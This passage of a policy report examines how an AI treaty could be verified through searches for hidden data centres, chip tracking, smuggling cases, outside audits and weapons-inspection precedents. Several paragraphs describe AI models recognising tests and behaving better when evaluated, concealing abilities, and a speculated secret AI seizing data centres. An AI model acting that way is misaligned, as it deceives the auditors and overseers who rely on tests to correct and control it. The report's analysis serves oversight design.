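| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Heavy industry, large cryptocurrency mines | $3 billion |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus factories and mines | $300 million |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals and hotels | $30 million |
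| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of US businesses | $3 million |

The power figures are based on H100s. If newer chips did twice as much work for the same electricity, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw only 5 megawatts, which is within the range where Clymer's program may fail.

Investigators can also use sales records to look for the chips instead of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the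 largest hidden cluster.

Calling these chips "traced" is an overstatement, however, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. For Nvidia's largest customers, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures describes dividing up Nvidia's revenue rather than following individual chips. If a company bought 50,000 chips and secretly resold 5,000, the figures might still credit it with all 50,000. The real upper limit could therefore be higher than a million.

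Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had located data centres holding only 15% of the chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true figure could be between 30% and 79%. Epoch looks mainly for large sites and says that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant capacity. A data centre's absence from the database is therefore little evidence that it doesn't exist.

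Smaller sites have fewer potential human sources because they need fewer builders, engineers and guards. If only five people know about a site and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 5%.

### Why the methods weaken together

Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent, because a site disguised as an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power. That is a good reason to use both to find large disguised sites. But both work less well on a smaller site, which uses less power and so needs less cooling equipment that a satellite could spot. A smaller site also needs fewer staff and chips, so informants and sales records become less useful too. Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately built programs fail together on hard cases, and here the prover can make the case harder by building a smaller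 site.

A single way of hiding a large site can defeat several detection methods at once. If a government put a data centre on a military base, it could keep aircraft away, supply its own electricity, swear the staff to secrecy and buy the chips from a classified budget. The site's military status would then be a common cause of failure for nearly every search method.

Other detection methods are of limited use for finding undeclared data centres. Instruments that detect vibrations from cooling machinery might help with an underground site, but they have to be nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic between chips in a training run stays inside the building.

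The searches also depend on one another for clues. Epoch learned from *The New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. It then searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes such images as a layer of independent verification. They can confirm what is at a known location, but the Mississippi search began with a newspaper report, and people running a secret project would try hard to prevent such a report.

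A prover could also scatter its chips. If it divided 100,000 H100s among 1,000 containers, and the verifier had an independent 1% chance of finding each container, the verifier would almost certainly find at least one. But if the containers all escaped notice for the same reason, their number wouldn't help the verifier much.

Training one model across many sites is difficult. The largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A state with its own cables and a strong reason to cheat might do better. Scher and Thiergart think progress in decentralised training could let sites of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, so a verifier might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

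### What a failed search proves

If several searches find nothing, how confident should the verifier be that no hidden data centre exists? Suppose it initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has one. In 1,000 such cases, 50 rivals would have a hidden site and 950 would not. The verifier makes three searches, each with a 60% chance of finding a site that exists.

If the searches are independent, the chance that all three miss a hidden site is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so they would miss about 3.2 of the 50 sites. If all three find nothing, the chance that a site exists is therefore 3.2/(3.2 + 950), or about 0.3%.

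Now suppose that all three searches look for the same sign, such as waste heat, and that a site which escapes one escapes them all. Together they would miss 20 of the 50 sites, the same number as a single search, leaving a chance of 20/(20 + 950), or about 2%. A verifier that wrongly treated the searches as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of six.

How much a failed search should lower suspicion also depends on the size of the site. If each search had only a 10% chance of finding a site with 1,000 chips, three independent searches that found nothing would reduce the estimated probability that the site exists from 5% to only 3.7%. A verifier should therefore report what size of site its searches could have found, since finding nothing might be reassuring about a site with 100,000 chips but nearly worthless as evidence about one with 1,000.

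People who start with different levels of suspicion will also draw different conclusions from the same searches. If the searches found nothing, an official who had put the chance of an undeclared data centre at 30% would lower it to about 3% if the searches were independent, and to 15% if they all looked for the same sign.

### How much could China hide?

Plan A estimates how much computing power could escape all these searches. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it well, while the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The forecasters' 80% range for what China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity.

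*Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the scenario, argues that most AI chips are in data centres so large that they are hard to hide. Customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, would lead to most of the others. Together these methods would locate about 98.5% of existing chips. The estimate of what a diversion effort could obtain also depends a good deal on judgement. Members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

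The scenario assumes that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range corresponds to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. In the version with a secret Chinese project, that project has about 500,000, somewhat fewer than xAI had at the end of 2025. They would fill 50 sites of 10,000 each, which is about the size at which satellite searches become unreliable. One of the plan's authors thinks the United States would very probably detect a project that large eventually, even if it missed the original diversion.

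Alexander reports that the forecasters calculated the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research openly, so a secret project with 500,000 would have one two-hundredth of the open research's computing power. The plan also tries to make progress depend more on adding chips than on improving algorithms, because a secret project that copied the algorithms would still lack the chips.

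Some readers think the danger is a much more efficient algorithm. One assumed that imitating a human brain takes about 10^15 calculations a second, roughly what an H100 can do, so a secret project with 1.5 million chips could run more than a million artificial minds. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* responds to a similar worry by saying that sudden improvements of this kind, made with far less computing power than the frontier uses, have been rare.

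The reply is reasonable, because knowing how many calculations a brain needs doesn't give anyone the program, and a secret project would have fewer chips for experiments. But the estimate of a decade depends on the assumption that nobody makes such a discovery, and counting chips can't test that assumption.

The same number of hidden chips could also matter more under a different agreement. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one reader proposed destroying the factories that make advanced chips. A reply defending the plan warned that 100,000 hidden chips might then give their owner a real advantage, because the secret project could keep improving its algorithms while everyone else made no progress.

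The reader thought spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering such a project, and that most of the chips would probably fail after about five years. The reader also argued that Plan A itself might be more vulnerable, because a secretly built AI could take control of the many data centres and robots that the plan allows. In a world without them, it would first have to build an industry that others could see. These guesses have little evidence behind them, but the argument is a good reason not to assume that 1% is safe regardless of what else an agreement permits.

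### Counting chips from the factory

Counting chips as factories make them can reveal small diversions as well as large ones. The verifier records every new chip, then subtracts destroyed chips and those that inspectors can find in declared data centres. The remainder is the number of missing chips, and it is the same wherever they are hidden.

Tracking AI chips is practical because so few companies can make them. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins the chips' parts together. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the necessary high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think chip tracking could work in principle whatever limit an agreement sets, and that nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier chips. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for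 secret buildings.

However, the count has to be very accurate. A 1% error in a world total of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips, enough for 20 hidden sites of 10,000 each. Tracking new chips also doesn't cover those sold before tracking began. The verifier would have to find these older chips through declarations and searches, although they would matter less as they wore out and factories made more new ones.

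A gap between the number of chips a company has imported and the number counted at its sites can show that a search is needed, though not where to look. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 across the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the missing 50,000 as a possible smuggling case. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch's calculation allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

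### What smuggling reveals about the gaps

Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls. That is roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. These chips are not necessarily in hidden data centres. The central estimate is about 0.3% of the world total that Plan A assumes for 2029, which is within the plan's range for what China could hide.

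Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. First, it added up reported diversions, discounted doubtful ones, and assumed that investigators and journalists had discovered about a quarter of all smuggling. That gave a central estimate of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because both ranges are very wide and some reported cases contribute to both. The assumption that a quarter of smuggling is detected draws on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in the list of diversions, so the first estimate depends heavily on them.

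Earlier estimates do not provide fully separate confirmation either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Epoch based much of its grey-market calculation on the CNAS model, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started its own estimate from the CNAS figure. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers or how much they sold, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

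The Super Micro case shows how someone can defeat both chip records and a physical inspection. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China illegally. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that, according to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China. One of the three, a contractor, has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The other two have not, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

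Prosecutors say that the contractor and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers before a US Commerce Department inspection. They allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. An inspector who compared the stickers with the sales records could have found that they all matched. Switching on a random sample of the servers would probably have revealed the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, but the footage could have prevented the deception only if someone had watched it in time.

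TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* describes another smuggling network that, according to the US Justice Department, took Nvidia chips to an American warehouse and replaced their labels with those of a fake brand, "Sandkyan". A tracking system that relied on labels would have lost the chips before they left the country.

US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some AI chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. A tracker can work even if the paperwork is false. But if it is in the packaging, smugglers could leave it behind by moving the servers to new boxes. Prosecutors say servers were reboxed in the Super Micro case.

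Penalties may also be too small to deter smuggling. In one case on Epoch's list, servers that cost about $50 million sold for about $103 million in China. Investigators often discover smuggling only after the chips have arrived, when the seller may already have the money. If the chance of discovery is one in four and smugglers keep their profit either way, the penalty must exceed four times the profit to deter them, or over $200 million in this case. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a prison sentence of one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally, although a long investigation and the loss of a business add to the penalty.

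An international agreement could close some of these gaps. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so Chinese police have no reason to help enforce American export controls. A treaty would require them to investigate private smugglers. The police would be much less useful if their own government was diverting the chips, especially Chinese-made chips, which never appear in American export records. Plan A would therefore let both countries send auditors into chip factories, including those in China.

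## Outside audits of AI companies

An auditor with access to a chip factory or an AI company must also be willing to report what they find. That may depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, and some of the best evidence on this comes from audits of polluting factories in western India.

### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of what they release into the air and water. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator.

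Their trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a random half of them had a new system. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (then about $900) from a common pool. Factories that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was probably too little to cover the cost of sampling. Engineers from independent colleges also made unannounced visits to recheck one reading in five. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned more.

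Near the end of the trial, the engineers rechecked some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

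The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The drop can't be due to better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely high readings among the other factories, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the difference. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those slightly above it had little reason to clean up even when their auditors told the truth.

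The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, so the bonus probably helped. The rechecks probably helped too. An auditor who falsified ten readings, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, had an 89% chance that the engineers would recheck at least one.

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these rules, auditors competed for customers who wanted a favourable report.

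### A car that recognised its test

Rechecking a reading works only if the polluter behaves the same way both times. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in official emissions tests than on the road. The tests took place in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the cars monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls up fully when these matched a test and turned them down on the road.

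In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had passed laboratory tests on rollers. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments were unlikely to be at fault.

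A regulator could have repeated the laboratory test a hundred times and seen the car pass every time. The road measurement was less precise, because hills, traffic and weather all affect emissions, but it was precise enough to show that a car was emitting many times the limit.

After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a repair that didn't work. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Buybacks, compensation for owners and other costs brought the total to more than €30 billion.

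### Who would audit the AI companies

AI companies already invite outsiders to test their models, but largely on terms the companies choose. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 calculations. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act, including by following its own framework. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy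 influence.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further. It would require annual audits of large developers. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. This private body, licensed by the Commerce Department, would report on them at least every six months.

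The bill is unlikely to stay in this form. One of its main authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

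The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. Companies can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, but a company can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties since August 2026.

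China relies on its own officials to check AI companies. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. They have no equivalent of Amodei's proposal, under which an independent evaluator would work inside the company while it trained a model, and specified dangerous capabilities would trigger a checkpoint.

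| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who picks and pays the auditor | Access | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | The company | Necessary materials, under the company's security rules | Redacted report; possible fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers | Bill under revision | The company, from a licensed list | Records, staff and systems | Recommended corrections; emergency order if the danger is imminent |
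| Amodei's evaluators | Proposal | Not settled | The same as an employee, during training | A checkpoint if the model crosses a danger threshold |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, backed by law | The company | Enough to evaluate the model properly | The Commission can demand changes, restrict the model or impose a fine |
| China's inspections | Law for public services | The state | Training data, labelling and algorithms | Order to correct the problem or suspend the service |

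### Would these auditors tell the truth?

Illinois lets a company choose its own auditor, which was the part of Gujarat's old system that caused the most trouble. The Act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But an auditor may hope for next year's contract. Few companies are large enough to need these audits, so each client could provide a large share of an auditor's income from them. An auditor with five clients paying equal fees, for example, would lose a fifth of that income if one left.

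The state could change this by raising the fees that SB 315 already charges the companies to cover its administrative costs. The larger fees could pay for auditors whom the state assigns at random and for a second team to recheck some of their work.

Rechecking an AI audit would be harder than rechecking in Gujarat, where engineers could return to the same chimney and take another sample, because an AI audit depends more on judgement. Honest auditors might disagree about whether a company's precautions were adequate, so conflicting conclusions wouldn't prove that an auditor had lied. A second team could still rerun some of the tests, compare the logs with the report, and check that the first auditor had examined the documents it listed.

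The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a stronger reason to be careful, because the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection. The verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended a suitable correction that the company ignored. This resembles Gujarat's bonus for accuracy, though it might encourage verifiers to list every weakness they can imagine, leaving the government to find the serious ones.

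Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomes the bill as a way to create a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could improve their methods, but Gujarat's auditors competed by offering cheap reports with readings that suited their clients. Such a market would depend heavily on the licensing authority noticing bad work and acting on it.

An evaluator inside the company would see far more than one who visited once a year, but might grow sympathetic to colleagues there over time. Duflo and colleagues discuss earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved with a client. Their own results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. Amodei's plan would therefore be stronger if someone other than the company appointed, paid and regularly replaced the evaluators.

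Chinese inspectors don't depend on a company for their income, but this helps only those who trust the Chinese government. If the government and a company were breaking a treaty together, the inspectors would be working for one of the violators. China would have similar reason to doubt an American verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act also exclude lawful activity by the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. These audits are designed for companies, and a treaty would need inspectors whom the other country had some part in choosing.

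### What happens to the findings

An honest report may still have little effect. Under SB 315, the auditor describes any serious departures from the rules and recommends improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. Although the auditor must see the unredacted material it needs, state officials are guaranteed access only to the redacted version.

Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines. If a company made $100 million by breaking its framework to release a model a month early, a $1 million fine would take only 1% of that profit, even if the state was certain to find out. The fine alone would deter very little, though the company would also have to consider its reputation and possible lawsuits.

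The FRONTIER Act's fines could grow much larger, because each day of a violation would carry a separate fine of up to $1 million. In the same example, the fines could exceed the profit after 100 days. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million.

A verifier may also need the power to stop what a company is doing. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* noted that an earlier draft of the federal bill, from June, had no way to make companies follow a verifier's recommendations. An aide to Trahan said the introduced version would require them to. The July text refers to duties to take corrective action and calls for would-be verifiers to explain how they would prescribe it. According to BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could also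 issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Those orders would depend on a political appointee, who may be reluctant to shut down one of the country's most valuable companies.

### Why several audits can miss the same thing

Three audits of an AI company may amount to only one real check on its behaviour if the company gives all three auditors the same documents. If the company left a training run out of those documents, none of the auditors would find it.

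Suppose 40% of serious violations leave no trace in the documents, and each auditor independently notices half of the rest. Three auditors would together catch 52.5% of violations, and a fourth would raise this to 56%. Adding confidential interviews instead, with an independent 30% chance of exposing any violation, would raise it to 67%. The interviews are less likely than a fourth auditor to catch a violation that left a trace in the documents, but they can also catch violations that left none.

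Auditors may also share a standard that is too weak. Under SB 315, they mainly check whether a company has followed a framework that it wrote itself, so a company that promised only a few easy tests could pass every year. Transformer considered the June draft stronger because its licensed verifiers would also judge whether the company's precautions were adequate. The July bill keeps that requirement but defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Auditors who accept the company's forecast of the benefits could therefore all make the same mistake.

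Auditors may also share test suites, which are sets of questions or tasks given to a model, perhaps to see whether it would help someone make a weapon or try to disable its monitoring. A gap in a shared suite affects every auditor that uses it. A company that knew the questions could also train the model to answer them well without making it safer in other situations. AI auditors built on similar models could also make the same mistakes as each other.

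The closest parallel with Volkswagen is a model that recognises when someone is testing it. Developers often report signs of this in a system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and test results. In its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model suggested it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations run by an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed patterns inside the model associated with recognising tests, it behaved worse in some cases, which suggests that recognising tests had improved its results.

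Transformer reported in June 2026 that Neo Research, an independent safety group in Asia, had also found rising awareness of tests in newer Chinese models, including DeepSeek v4 Pro. The group found little evidence of misbehaviour in DeepSeek's model, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so if the model recognised that it was being tested. The researchers counted only cases in which a model's output mentioned the possibility of a test, so they may have missed cases in which it recognised a test without mentioning it. Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese safety guidance now lists models deceiving their evaluators as a risk.

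Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to cheat, whereas an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it, but both could mislead an auditor. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. If it can't distinguish tests from real work, 300 tests have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 tests to get back to 95%. More testing won't reveal the problem if the model recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them.

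An auditor could do the equivalent of a road measurement on an AI model by taking a random sample of the tasks it had performed inside the company and looking for behaviour that hadn't appeared in the tests. The company would have to remove customers' personal details or let auditors read the records on its premises. The company could also commit to a hash of the model's weights, so that the auditor could check that it hadn't supplied a safer version for testing.

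Records of real use are less helpful for finding hidden abilities. If nobody has asked a model to design a dangerous virus, its records won't show whether it can. Evaluators can look for such abilities by giving the model extra training on a related task, since a model that has been hiding a skill may then improve suspiciously fast. This requires more access than a chat window provides. The FRONTIER Act would give its licensed verifiers access to systems and staff, while SB 315 entitles auditors only to the materials they reasonably need.

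### Staff who report violations

An employee may know that a record is false because they saw someone change it. Staff reports therefore provide evidence that doesn't depend on the company's documents or the auditor's choice of tests, though employees must be willing to risk their careers to come forward.

In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them too little protection. Those laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

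Audit laws can partly solve this problem. Once SB 315 makes a company follow its own safety framework, skipping a promised test will break the law, and an employee can report it without having to prove that anyone was in danger. Companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

But SB 315's special protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who noticed an undeclared training run might not qualify, and would then have to rely on Illinois's general whistleblower law. SB 315 forbids retaliation, but doesn't list it among the violations that can bring a fine, and gives employees no new right to sue. California's law, in force since January 2026, protects a similarly narrow group but lets them sue their employer.

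Suppose 20 people know about a violation and only five have legal protection. If each protected person has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, and each of the others has a 1% chance, there is a 33% chance that somebody will. If all 20 had protection, the chance would be 64%.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act included a federal ban on retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act left it out. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, finds the omission odd because the bill also creates a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident. An employee could use the channel, but the bill would not protect them from retaliation.

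A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the bill's sponsor plans to bring it back.

European law covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors and former staff in any role, and lets them report directly to the authorities. If an employer punishes someone after a report, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. The EU's AI Office also takes anonymous reports online. The main gap is that most people who build frontier models work in the United States, where a European court can do little to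 get them their jobs back.

### Cost and secrecy

Technology companies object that every new state law adds another set of rules. Keith reported that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that inconsistent requirements are especially expensive for smaller businesses and could lead some to withdraw from a state.

The association estimates that replacing state AI laws with a national standard would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, assuming AI would spread faster. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for working out the cost of a safety audit.

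The argument about small businesses is also weak here, because the audit laws exempt them. If an audit cost $10 million a year, it would equal 2% of revenue for the smallest company covered by SB 315, and about 0.3% of annual AI spending for a company that only just qualified for the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers. A company racing its competitors might lose more from a month's delay than from the auditor's bill, which is a reason to have evaluators work during training rather than after it.

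A more serious objection is that an auditor with broad access could leak a company's methods or give spies another way to steal them. SB 315 therefore lets companies require auditors to work on company premises and forbid them to take notes or copy files. These restrictions protect secrets, but they also make the audit hard to recheck, because a second team would have no notes or copied files to review.

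The FRONTIER Act strikes a better balance. It would require a company's security rules to be narrowly designed to protect secrets, and would require licensed verifiers to report any serious limit on what they could see. A company could also keep the auditor's notes in a locked room on its own site, where the second team could read them. The auditors themselves would still pose some risk, so they would need careful vetting.

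Trahan's proposed changes would let states keep stricter laws, so companies may still face several sets of rules. Regulators could reduce the cost by accepting one another's audits. SB 315 already lets a company meet its requirements by following federal rules that Illinois recognises as equivalent. If the US federal government and the EU made similar arrangements, the company might avoid two audits, but three regulators' clean reports would all depend on one auditor's visit. The regulators could use some of the savings for unannounced rechecks by a different team.

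## Weapons inspections in Iraq, North Korea and under the INF Treaty

Inspectors of Iraq's nuclear sites in the 1980s missed a secret weapons programme that employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. They didn't depend on Iraq for their income, so they missed it without the pressure that corrupted Gujarat's auditors. Nuclear and missile inspections are the longest record of how combined checks perform against states, and that record includes both missed violations and false alarms.

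### What the inspectors watched in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and accept inspections by the IAEA. The inspections concentrate on the material for a bomb, which is the hardest part to obtain. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that can explode, so a plant has to enrich it by raising that share, ideally to about 90%. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside reactor fuel. A chemical plant has to separate it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

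Under the IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, each site kept accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors measured the stock to see whether it matched. Seals showed whether anyone had opened a container since the last visit, and cameras photographed storage areas between visits. All of these checks relied on Iraq's own declaration. If accounts, seals and cameras each independently detected 90% of thefts from a declared store, together they would detect 99.9%, but they could not detect a factory that Iraq hadn't declared.

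In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded by the US government laboratory PNNL, former inspectors recall that they had access to only four places among the hundreds of buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq built an earth bank more than 30 metres high, which hid the rest from outside. Inspectors came twice a year, in April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work in the months between.

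Iraq developed its enrichment machines at the same site. The machines turned uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bent it with a magnet. The slightly lighter uranium-235 atoms followed a tighter curve and landed in a separate container. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) describes the factory that Iraq was building for these machines at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Its main hall had room for 70 machines. At full performance, the factory could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Only eight machines were working when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and Tarmiya had made about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of just 4%.

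Intelligence agencies could have provided a check that didn't depend on Iraq's declaration, but they overlooked these machines too. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. The agencies, the IAEA and independent experts assumed that nobody would use it again. Iraq encouraged the mistake by buying ordinary parts. It ordered the huge iron cores for its magnets from Europe in a rough shape that would raise no suspicion, and finished them at home.

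Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin it at very high speed. Building them required specialised steel and machine tools from abroad, and some governments had noticed the purchases. But the IAEA's policy was not to work with intelligence agencies, and Davis and Kay think it would probably have refused such information if offered it. Monitoring purchases could have supported the IAEA's inspections only if the agency had received the findings.

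Even the declared material was less secure than the accounts suggested. Iraq secretly made about three grams of plutonium by putting fuel into a dummy bundle meant for display and running it in an inspected reactor. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it planned to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), this could have given Iraq enough for one small weapon by the end of 1991, although its scientists didn't expect to be able to assemble one before the end of 1992. The IAEA would have noticed the missing fuel at its next visit, perhaps six months after the work began.

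### How the programme came out

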